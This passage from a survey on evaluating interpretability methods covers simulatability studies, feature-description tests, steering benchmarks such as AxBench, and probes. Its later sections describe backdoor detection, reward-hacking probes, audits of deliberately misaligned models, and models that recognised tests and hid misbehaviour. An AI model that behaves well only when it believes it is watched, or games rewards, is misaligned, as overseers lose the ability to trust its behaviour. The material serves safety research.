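Marconato and colleagues point to a related 2025 finding by Stein and colleagues. Language models that had to write both the concepts and the program for a task sometimes invented poorly grounded symbols that still gave high accuracy. Here the ambiguity doesn't come from a fixed set of rules, but accuracy on answers is just as poor a test of whether the symbols mean what they say.

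An evaluation should therefore score the translation separately. Suppose experts write their own formal version of 200 problems, and a system produces these (invented) results:

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Translation matches the experts' version, answer right | 150 |
| Translation runs but has a different meaning, answer right | 20 |
| Translation runs but has a different meaning, answer wrong | 20 |
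| Translation does not run | 10 |

The system answers 85% of the problems correctly but translates only 75% correctly. If it uses the solver's error messages to repair its translations, it can fix at most the ten that do not run. The other 40 wrong translations are valid formulas about a different problem, so the solver reports no errors.

Once someone has matched the vocabulary of the two versions, the solver can help with the scoring by checking whether each implies the other. In the certificate example, it would find a case in which nobody passed and nobody received a certificate. The experts' sentence is true in that case and the careless translation is false, so the two differ in meaning. Running the solver on the experts' version also shows which failures don't come from translation, such as running out of time.

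Expert versions are expensive, and some sentences have more than one defensible translation. A cheaper test is to write variants of each problem that change the answer, like the question about Ben, and count a problem as solved only if the system gets every variant right.

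## Test whether the explanation helps someone predict the model

Researchers measure how useful an explanation is by asking people to predict the model's answers on new inputs, with and without the explanation. The improvement in accuracy is the prediction gain. Many papers call the underlying property simulatability. In forward simulation, people predict the answer to a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they predict how a change to the input would affect the answer, or look for a change that would alter the answer.

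When people are tested on predicting a model, the correct response is the model's answer, even when the model is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) scores a study of bird photographs this way and records separately whether people identified the bird. But if a classifier is 90% accurate, a birdwatcher who knows nothing about it can match about 90% of its answers by naming the right bird. If the researcher picks half of the test photographs from those the classifier got wrong, this strategy scores only 50%.

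The explanation also mustn't reveal the answer. "It has a robin's red breast" reveals the label whether or not the classifier used the breast. It is safer to explain some inputs and test people on others, or to explain the model as a whole.

### How large a study has to be

Suppose two groups predict how a classifier will label photographs of rooms. Both see the same examples of its labels, and one group also gets rules extracted from the classifier. The group without the rules predicts correctly 64% of the time and the group with them 72%, a gain of 8 percentage points.

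If each person answers 25 questions, that gain amounts to two questions (18 right instead of 16). Luck alone gives one person's score a standard error of about 10 points, so the study needs many people. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a true gain d, the number of people per group is roughly

n = 2(1.64 + 0.84)²σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation of people's scores. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, assumed a σ of 17.3 points for a test of 20 questions, which means that 50 people per group can detect a gain of 8.6 points. A gain of 8 points needs about 58. In their best-performing group, σ turned out to be 23.7, and at that level the study would need about 110 people per group. More questions per person help only up to a point, because people differ in ability. With σ at 17.3, going from 20 questions to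 80 lowers the requirement from 58 people to about 43.

The inputs are a sample too. Suppose the benefit of the rules varies from photograph to photograph with a standard deviation of 25 points. If everyone sees the same 25 photographs, the choice of photographs contributes a standard error of 5 points, and recruiting more people won't reduce it. With 200 photographs, it falls to 1.8 points. A reasonable design would have 100 people per group, each answering 20 questions drawn from a pool of 200 photographs. The 95% interval around a gain of 8 points would then run from about 2 to 14. That is credible evidence that the rules help, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

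### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

Asking people whether they like an explanation, trust it or feel that they understand the model is much easier than testing whether they can predict it, but their answers can be badly misleading. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a related question. After people read GPT-4's own explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be chance in a study of this size.

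The change in accuracy also depended on the follow-up questions. Accuracy rose 6 points when the follow-up included extra background facts and fell 2 points when GPT-3.5 had written the follow-up. Some explanations misled people. One participant dropped a correct prediction because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, which seemed to imply that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but their human results support this only weakly.

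Baer and colleagues tested whether more faithful explanations help people more. They asked 200 people to predict how an AI would classify wavy lines. A small peak or valley in each line determined its class, but the line also had random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the part that supposedly mattered. It covered the decisive region exactly for one group and was shifted for the others, leaving an overlap of 85%, 70% or 55%. Because the AI was simulated, the researchers knew the correct explanation exactly.

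After 20 practice trials with feedback, people with fully correct heatmaps predicted 69.0% of the model's answers correctly. The other groups scored 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5%, and guessing would give 50%. The difference between full and 85% overlap was inconclusive, but heatmaps with 70% overlap barely helped. Of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, some still scored near chance, and only 14 could afterwards name the pattern that determined the model's answers. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern.

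People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their own accuracy only in the group with fully correct heatmaps. This may be partly because scores in the 70% and 55% groups were all close to chance, so they varied too little to show much correlation. Still, someone who doesn't know whether an explanation is correct can't rely on the feeling that it makes sense.

### Studies of rules and concepts

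In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) ran a larger study of extracted rules. They trained small neural networks to classify mushrooms or wines from six attributes, then summarised each network either as a decision tree of if-then rules or as a list of weights to multiply by the attribute values and add up. Each summary matched the network on 90% of the test cases. The 340 participants each predicted the network's answer in 40 cases, seeing the summary in some but not others.

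With the rules visible, people were right 78.7% of the time on mushrooms and 74.8% on wines. With the rules hidden, they scored 63.9% on both. Anyone who applied the rules perfectly would have scored 90%, so people's mistakes in using the rules reduced accuracy more than the rules' own errors in describing the network. Two-level and three-level trees gave similar results, but that is a narrow range of rule-set sizes.

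The gains of 15 and 11 points may understate the benefit of the rules, because people in the "hidden" trials had seen the rules in other trials and could remember some of them. The lack of a group that never saw the explanations also makes the results for weights hard to interpret. Hiding the weights made no significant difference, which Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute to weights being easier to remember. That is plausible for wines, where people scored 72.3% with the weights hidden. But on mushrooms they scored only 65.6% even with the weights shown, so the weights may not have helped.

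When people had to change one attribute of a wine so that the network would change its answer, those who had learned the rules succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 43.6% of the time for those who had learned the weights. An explanation that helps people predict a model's output may therefore be a poor guide to changing that output, which is what a rejected loan applicant would want to do. The results cover only people who passed a comprehension check, which another 300 failed.

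*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports studies of experts and lay people who could edit the concepts in a concept bottleneck model. When the model was accurate, nearly 75% of lay participants' edits changed whether a concept was present, and their recall of the concepts eventually improved. The paper presents this as a sign that they were using the concepts to learn how the model worked. Experts made fewer edits over time, perhaps because they had learned the model's behaviour. But they also reported giving its predictions little weight, so they may just have lost interest in it. Testing whether they could predict the model's outputs would help distinguish these possibilities.

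### Studies of features and circuits

Controlled studies of mechanistic explanations appear to be much rarer. A search of preprints found none in which people used features or circuits to predict a language model's answers, though it may have missed some.

The closest study it found concerns image models. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared single neurons with learned directions in two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, in experiments with 481 people. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit, nine contrasting images, and two new ones. The participant had to choose the new image that shared the pattern of the first nine.

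In the first experiment, people could choose correctly without noticing the pattern. If the contrasting images all showed monkeys, for example, they could choose the new image without a monkey. Colin and colleagues therefore matched the kinds of object in the two sets. In ResNet50, people then chose correctly 85.1% of the time for learned directions and 76.2% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. In VGG16, the figures were 81.5% and 77.1%. They acknowledge that the matching only partly solved the problem.

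These results bear on the dispute over whether to treat neurons as the units of analysis, but they cover only two older image networks, and the directions came from matrix factorisation, not a sparse autoencoder. More importantly, people predicted what activates a unit, not what the network would answer. Someone could recognise every pattern without knowing how the network combines them.

The explanation of the Mary and John circuit could be tested directly by having one group read the published account of its steps and another read nothing. Both groups would then predict GPT-2 small's answers on a set of sentences, half of which the model gets wrong. Following the account always leads to the correct name, so anyone who followed it would score 50%. People might score higher with an account that included the causes of the model's errors, and the experiment would show whether they could use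 it.

### Language models in place of participants

Human studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a language model in place of the participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this substitute on text classifiers. The classifier got half of the test texts wrong, so a language model that always gave the true label would predict the classifier's output 50% of the time.

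With only the task description and the class names, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets. To reach 70%, they had to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors without seeing any of its answers. Presumably the same texts were hard for the language models and the classifier. Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly, even when the explanations differed greatly in quality. In a task to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method linked dentists to words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", while another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against the class. Both methods averaged 71.2%.

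One remedy is to rename the classes "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on, so that the language model has to learn what they mean. Poché and colleagues showed a flaw in this remedy by testing an explanation that deliberately gave only the name of the predicted class. From it, the language model could learn that Class_0 meant "surgeon" but nothing about how the classifier worked, yet it beat every real method. They recommend including this explanation as a baseline, testing more of the classifier's errors and using several language models as participants.

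The explanations that help language models may also differ from those that help people. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one, compared with 2 points for people. Some of this difference may arise because the language models could decline to guess. But on the same yes/no questions, the language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time.

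*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that, before training, language models' explanations of their own behaviour did not help any of five simulators predict what the models would do. After the models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. A gain measured with one simulator may therefore not carry over to another, let alone to people.

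### Descriptions of features

Language models also write most feature descriptions, because a sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features. To test a description such as "names of cities in Colorado", researchers give it to a second model, which tries to predict when the feature fires. This test has three common forms.

| Test | Task for the second model | How a poor description can pass |
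|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decide whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage | The other passages are so different that even a vague description rules them out |
| Simulation | Predict the feature's activation at every token | A broad description covers every real activation and costs little in false alarms |
| Input synthesis | Write new text that makes the feature fire | The description gives one trigger and omits others |

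Researchers usually score simulation by the correlation between predicted and real activations. The research group EleutherAI points out that this favours broad descriptions. Suppose a text of 1,000 words contains "stop" 20 times, and a feature fires only on the 10 that follow "don't". A model given only the explanation "fires on the word 'stop'" will predict an activation on all 20. Half of its predicted activations are wrong, but the correlation is still 0.70.

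Detection needs one answer per passage instead of one per token, so researchers can test many more texts. They need to include near misses to make the test demanding, such as passages with "stop" but not "don't stop". Combining tests also helps. *SAGE* (2025), a system in which several agents based on GPT-5 write and revise descriptions, reports both a generative score and accuracy at predicting activations on held-out text. Researchers still need to compare good scores with a baseline, since descriptions can also score well on networks with random weights.

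### Goodfire's neuron descriptions

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire applied all three tests to neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI research agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and a separate judge model used those descriptions to make predictions.

In the detection test, the judge distinguished passages on which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This shows the descriptions are informative, but random text is an easy comparison. The accuracy figure can also make a description seem more useful for search than it is. Suppose a neuron fires on 1 in every 1,000 passages and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 on which the neuron fires and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so the neuron would fire on only about 2% of the flagged passages.

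The simulation test was more demanding than a correlation. It gave more weight to errors that did more harm to the language model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which made those predictions worse, and then measured how much of the damage they could undo with activations that the judge had predicted from the neuron's description. The predicted activations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. If switching a neuron off did 100 units of damage and the best possible restoration undid 80, the simulation would undo about 58. The result applies to strong activations, where the neurons had most of their influence.

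For input synthesis, a language model used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify real triggers and don't just summarise the examples the agents had seen. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions are complete, because a neuron that responds strongly to the described text may also respond to something else.

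The three tests show that short descriptions can predict what many neurons do, which is a necessary step toward using those descriptions to explain the language model. None of the tests involved people or required anyone to predict the model's answers.

### The choice of texts

How readable a neuron seems also depends on the texts that researchers use. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. Their own "John" neuron, active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, shows how this can happen. The description "password-cracking tools" might get an excellent score on a collection of security manuals and fail on religious texts, while "Gospel authors" might do the reverse.

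testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection to Goodfire's work. People want interpretability partly to anticipate how models will behave in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail where they matter most. The post asks which texts Goodfire used and proposes several harder kinds:

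- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words strung together
- "glitch" tokens, which make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that training has given special emphasis
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

It also suggests checking whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour better than a simple baseline, reading the prompt alone. Human studies make this comparison when they test people with and without an explanation.

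The post reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that Goodfire's descriptions fail on such texts. The synthesis result partly addresses the objection, because the descriptions led to effective inputs outside the corpus. But a language model wrote those inputs to fit the descriptions, so they couldn't reveal triggers that the descriptions missed. Testing the descriptions unchanged on jailbreaks would be more informative.

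### When a feature fires and what it does

A description can predict a neuron's activity on every kind of text and still leave out the neuron's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap report that an automated description of when the "John" neuron is active never mentions "John", the word the neuron promotes.

The reason is that a neuron uses different weights for its input and its output. In simplified form,

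a = f(w_in · x)  and  contribution = a · w_out

where x is the neuron's input, a is its activation, and w_out is its fixed output vector. Detection and input synthesis test only what determines a. If someone reversed the sign of w_out, the neuron would fire on exactly the same texts, and its description would get exactly the same scores. But it would now push the model away from "John". SAE features have the same problem, because the encoder determines when a feature is active and the decoder determines what it contributes.

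Goodfire's simulation test involves the output, but it doesn't test whether the explanation describes what the neuron adds to it. The predicted activations pass through the neuron's real output weights, so the judge only has to predict when the neuron fires and how strongly. Tigges and colleagues' tracing of connections is more relevant to the neuron's effect on the output.

Testing a claim about a feature's effect requires predicting that effect. For example, a researcher could amplify one feature, collect the text the model then writes, and ask a judge which of four descriptions belongs to the amplified feature. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. A description of the "John" neuron as "password-cracking tools and Gospel authors" might do well in detection but little better than guessing on this test, while "makes the model write 'John'" would probably do poorly in detection and well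 on this test.

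## Test control and practical use against simpler tools

If amplifying the "John" neuron makes a language model write "John" more often, the neuron gives an engineer some control over the model. But the engineer could also have typed "mention someone called John". To show that a control method is useful, researchers have to compare it with simpler alternatives, usually prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour).

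### What a control test measures

Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse more harmful requests. The developer tries three methods on 200 harmful requests, 200 harmless ones and a set of maths problems, with these invented results:

| Measure | No change | Steering vector | Prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 60% | 90% | 88% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 20% | 4% | 5% |
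| Maths problems solved | 70% | 58% | 69% | 68% |

The steering vector makes the model refuse one harmless request in five and lowers its maths score by 12 points. A paper that reported only the first row would leave out these side effects and could call the vector a success. Reducing the steering strength α would weaken both the side effects and the intended effect, so the fair comparison is between methods tuned to have the same intended effect.

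Averages also hide inconsistency. The rise from 60% to 90% could mean that 60 harmful requests switched from answered to refused, or that 70 did and another 10 switched from refused to answered. A safety team would want to know about those 10, so a control test should count the changes in each direction.

Tests of whether steering damages a model's other abilities have to resemble real use. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering could switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt, in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. It found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. One likely reason is that written answers are longer. If steering has a 1% chance of derailing the model at each token, it spoils a one-letter answer 1% of the time but a 200-token answer 87% of the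 time (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

*Ghost Hunt* also shows why detection and control need separate tests. The detector that caught the models trained to insert vulnerabilities in 2024 used simple yes/no questions about dangerous behaviour. Harabor and colleagues steered along a direction built from such questions, but this worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger.

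Changing a steering vector's strength α can change which effect it has, though researchers often assume that doubling α gives more of the same effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer well for one task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated third task. These results show that a direction need not have one fixed meaning, and that testing a vector at one strength is weak evidence of its effect at another. Because the vectors were trained to behave this way, the results don't show that ordinary steering vectors do the same.

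### AxBench

No common benchmark compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning until 2025, when Wu, Arora and colleagues built AxBench. They ran it on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The benchmark has one task for steering and another for detecting whether a text contains a concept.

In the steering task, a method has to bring a given concept, such as cake, into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model acting as judge rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: does it express the concept (C), does it follow the instruction (I), and is it fluent (F)? The score is the harmonic mean:

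score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Suppose the instruction is to explain how to change a tyre.

| Answer | C | I | F | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear instructions that compare the tyre to a layer cake throughout | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clear instructions with one passing mention of cake | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| A fluent cake recipe | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Clear instructions without cake | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

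An ordinary average would give each of the last two answers 1.33, even though one doesn't address the user's request and the other shows no steering.

Prompting was the best method for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Methods that read the model's activations, including a simple difference between two averages, were best at detection. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were not competitive on either task.

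The result is a serious problem for anyone who recommends SAEs as a general way to steer, but steering can still be useful. Cake is easy to ask for in a prompt, but prompting works less well when the request would interfere with the behaviour, as when a tester wants a model to stop treating its input as a possible test. The scores also reveal little about side effects, because the judge checks only whether the steered answers are fluent and follow instructions, so a method could pass and still make the model worse at arithmetic.

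### Choosing better features

Researchers usually name an SAE feature after the texts that activate it, but AxBench scores the feature's effect on what the model writes. The "John" neuron is an example of how much the two can differ. Later work therefore selected features by their effect on the output.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored their steering by AxBench's procedure. For each SAE they drew 100 features at random and used ten instructions, five to choose the best of six steering strengths and five to score the result. They then compared two ways of selecting features. One was the "output score" that Arad, Mueller and Belinkov had proposed in 2025. The other was their own measure, the change in "token confidence", which is based on

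C_k = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

where the sum runs over the k tokens that the model considers most likely to come next. They amplified one feature at a time and preferred those that changed C_k the most. The table gives steering scores on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
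| Selected by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

A lower C_k can mean lower confidence, although Wang and colleagues describe it as higher confidence. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.20, so the more confident prediction has the higher value. This doesn't affect the selection, which ignores the sign of the change.

The reported average improvement over the output score is 52.52%. The averages in the table imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%, which average about 30%. The larger figure may be an average of the percentage gains for individual SAEs, which a few SAEs with very low starting scores could inflate.

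Selection also makes the task easier. It raises the average steering score by removing weak features, along with the concepts they were supposed to control, without improving how well any individual feature steers. This helps a developer who can choose among several features for the same concept, but not one who needs a concept whose only feature was discarded. Wang and colleagues also tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the subset that steered best, which may inflate the result. Even then, the best average is only a fifth of the maximum.

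### Do readable features steer better?

The same 90 SAEs allowed Wang and colleagues to test a common assumption, that more interpretable features give better control. Their interpretability score was the detection test for feature descriptions. They compared every pair of SAEs and counted how often the one with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score. Kendall's τ summarises the count:

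τ = (share of pairs that agree) − (share of pairs that disagree)

Over all 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, ignoring ties, compared with 50% by chance.

The relationship depended on how many features were active per token. With about 50 active features, τ was 0.54, so the more interpretable SAE did better in about 77% of pairs. With 80 it was 0.35, and with 520 it was −0.22. Most SAEs in use have at most about 150 active features, so the overall figure may understate the relationship for them. But there were only 15 SAEs at each level, and the results for 80 and above could be due to chance.

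Noise probably weakened the correlation too. Each SAE was tested on its own random features, so some SAEs had easier concepts than others, and five instructions per concept is a small sample.

Wang and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that interpretability and usefulness are no longer linked once the features that steer best are selected. Their evidence is a τ of −0.07 between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain in steering score from selection, not its steering score afterwards. Suppose selection raises the score of a less interpretable SAE from 0.10 to 0.30 and that of a more interpretable one from 0.20 to 0.40. The more interpretable SAE steers better both before and after selection, but its score rises by 100% while the other's rises by 200%. A τ near zero for gains is therefore compatible with a positive link between interpretability and steering among the selected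 features. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a good detection score is weak evidence that an SAE will steer well, and that steering has to be measured directly.

Steering may not require learned features. In Part 2 of their study of neurons in open-weight models, Shone and Dunlap used the fixed output vectors of MLP neurons as steering vectors. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the texts that activate them most, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readouts. This worked about as well as trained steering methods and needed no dictionary or labelled examples.

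This result is useful to someone with no training data. But matching the trained methods is a lower standard than matching a good prompt, because prompting beat them on AxBench.

### Correcting concepts and editing rules

If a system computes its answer from named concepts, a user can change the answer by correcting a concept directly. In the addition system, for example, a user can correct a misread digit without searching for a steering strength, and the effect on the answer is certain because the arithmetic is fixed. The correction applies only to that input, though, so the network will misread the next similar image unless someone retrains it.

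Researchers score concept correction by replacing predicted concepts with true ones, a few at a time, and plotting the system's accuracy against the number replaced. The order matters, as this invented example with three concepts shows:

| Concepts corrected | Random order | Least certain first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 83% | 90% |
| 2 | 88% | 94% |
| 3 | 96% | 96% |
| Average height of the curve | 86% | 91% |

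Both curves end at 96% because correcting concepts can't fix the remaining errors, which come from the step that turns concepts into answers. The gap between the curves in the middle shows the value of telling the user which concept to check first.

The curve can also go down. The earlier system that reads images of 3 and 2 as 1 and 4 correctly answers 5 because its two errors cancel out. If a user corrects only the first digit, the system computes 3 + 4 and answers 7. Correcting the second digit as well brings the answer back to 5. Leakage can cause a similar drop. An evaluation that reports only the fully corrected result would miss both problems.

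The simplest alternative to correcting a system's concepts is to let the person give the answer. If the task is to add two digits, someone who has to identify both digits to correct the system can add them without it. Concept correction is more valuable when the person can judge the concepts but not the answer, such as a nurse who can see whether a symptom is present but does not know the diagnosis. A fair test therefore has real users make the corrections, including wrong ones, and compares the system alone, the user alone, and the system after the user's corrections. Replacing the predicted concepts with perfect labels gives only an upper limit on how much correction can help.

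Editing a rule changes every later decision that depends on it, so it can do more good or more harm than correcting one concept. For example, if a developer deleted the bedroom rule from NeSyViT's three rules for rooms, the next rule would label most bedrooms as bathrooms, because they contain no refrigerator or range. The developer might have expected the system to leave them unlabelled. This consequence is easy to predict with three rules but much harder with 400. A test of a rule edit, like a test of steering, should count both intended and unintended changes.

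All this assumes that the rules make the decision. If they only describe a network, editing them doesn't change the network. Suppose the rules match the network on 950 of 1,000 images, including 40 bedrooms that both mistake for kitchens. If a developer corrects the rule responsible, the network still calls all 40 images kitchens. The rules now describe the network less accurately, and their fidelity falls from 95% to 91%.

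To change what users receive, the developer can replace the network with the edited rules, as NeSyFOLD allows, and accept any loss of accuracy, or fine-tune the network on the edited rules' answers. With fine-tuning, the rules only supply training labels, so the developer has to test the retrained network like any other.

### Detecting harmful text

Interpretability can be used for monitoring as well as control. A detection task measures how well each tool separates the same harmful and harmless texts, preferably on kinds of text that were not used to build the tool. The comparison must also account for what each tool requires. Keyword search needs only a list of words, while a probe needs labelled examples.

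Shone and Dunlap found that their selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This suggests training a probe when labels are available and trying the neurons when they are not. The neurons could be most useful against a new kind of misuse, before anyone has collected examples.

SAEs did less well in a comparable role. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind worked on them for much of 2024, but its probes built on SAE features mostly did no better than other probes on unfamiliar text. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports similarly poor results when SAEs were used to remove hazardous knowledge from models. The team still considers SAEs useful for finding things in a model that nobody was looking for.

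The team regrets having measured progress by how well SAEs reconstructed activations with a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a lower error would allow people to do. They learned more from comparing SAEs with simple probes.

Simple probes now have ambitious uses, such as detecting reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that do this and presents them as efficient enough for real-time use at scale.

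The obvious alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the transcript, which may be more accurate but costs more. Suppose a developer has a million agent runs, few of which involve cheating, and the second model costs 5 cents a run and catches 95% of the cheating it reads. Checking every run costs $50,000. If a nearly free probe puts 90% of the cheating runs among the 2% it ranks as most suspicious, the second model can read only those 20,000 runs for $1,000 and catch about 86% of the cheating. A probe can be worth using even if it is less accurate than the second model, but an evaluation that compares only accuracy won't show this.

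### Finding a planted behaviour

An audit is a more demanding practical test, because the auditor doesn't know in advance what to look for. It usually goes as follows:

1. One team trains a model to have a hidden bad behaviour.
2. Auditors who don't know the behaviour investigate the model within a fixed budget of time or queries.
3. Some auditors get the interpretability tool, while others get only ordinary access, such as chatting with the model.
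4. The first team counts how many auditors in each group identify the behaviour.

The auditors can be people or AI agents, and using agents makes it practical to repeat the test enough times to tell whether the tool helps. If 12 of 20 audits succeed with the tool and 8 of 20 succeed without it, the difference could easily be due to chance.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of this kind. Its tool consists of two copies of the language model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to carry information about the activation. In the benchmark, agents with this tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model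 more successfully than agents with baseline tools. They could succeed even without the model's training data, which outside auditors seldom get.

Training does not directly reward the descriptions for being true, and the copy that writes them may invent things. This is less of a problem in an audit than in a monitor. An auditor who reads that the model is thinking about flattering the user can test the idea by running the model on new prompts, and a false lead only wastes time. A monitor that raises an alarm on every invented thought would be much harder to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also applied the tool to Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release and found cases in which it believed it was being tested but did not say so. They corroborated their findings with independent methods.

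Shone and Dunlap looked for planted behaviours by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They looked for backdoors and two subtler problems, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, but it requires the original model and only works for behaviours introduced in fine-tuning. A flaw that developed gradually during a model's main training leaves no clean earlier version to compare.

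Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, so success in the benchmark does not guarantee success in a real audit. In a real case, Anthropic's existing pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found misaligned behaviour at a rate of 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

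Here steering did something that a prompt might not, since telling a model "this is not a test" could well make it more suspicious. Nanda (2025) used the case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, to argue that simple steering can outperform more complex methods. The 8% still needs a check, because changing a model's activations may itself cause bad behaviour. Steering with vectors of the same size for unrelated concepts would show how much of the increase comes from the disturbance alone.

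### Near-term tasks or full understanding

Drawing on such cases, Google DeepMind's team gave up near-complete reverse engineering of networks as its main goal. It now works directly on safety problems and checks each project against a measurable task. Nanda and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complex only if these fail. They also allow for curiosity-driven research if it has a time limit and ends with a practical test. They concede that near-complete reverse engineering might succeed with more time and investment.

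Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved the same way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's output and written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

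*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model but are judged against methods that don't, so the work that survives is whatever beat the baseline, whether or not it produced understanding. The post gives natural language autoencoders as an example of a tool that fails by both standards, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description.

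A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that a field that funds only projects with a clear route to impact will miss its most important discoveries, since nobody could have predicted the practical benefits of Newton's or Darwin's work. Another commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from incremental work.

Christopher Potts helped build AxBench and knows how interpretability methods compare with prompts. He nevertheless argues for deeper theory in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), comparing AI researchers who see no need for it to structural engineers who see no need for models of wind shear. He thinks theory has already improved model design, since the discovery of induction heads led to better architectures.

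In August 2025, Potts had no example of interpretability succeeding on safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, circuit analysis played no part. If asked to vouch for a model's safety in the near term, Potts would rely on massive adversarial testing, but would also invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

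The two sides also disagree about whether full understanding is feasible. Nanda and colleagues think it is far out of reach. Cammarata thinks the outlook is much better than people feared, because researchers can study neurons directly and use AI agents to run experiments on a large scale. If that is right, the ambitious programme now takes less work than it did when Google DeepMind turned away from it. So far, though, the evidence is mostly about what individual neurons do, and a prediction can involve hundreds of thousands of them.

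The critics are right that a practical score cannot measure understanding. For example, a correct account of the strongest induction head would not improve a method's score in a steering comparison. Claims of understanding still need to be tested, but by other means, such as interchange interventions. Anyone who promotes a method as useful should still compare it with a prompt.

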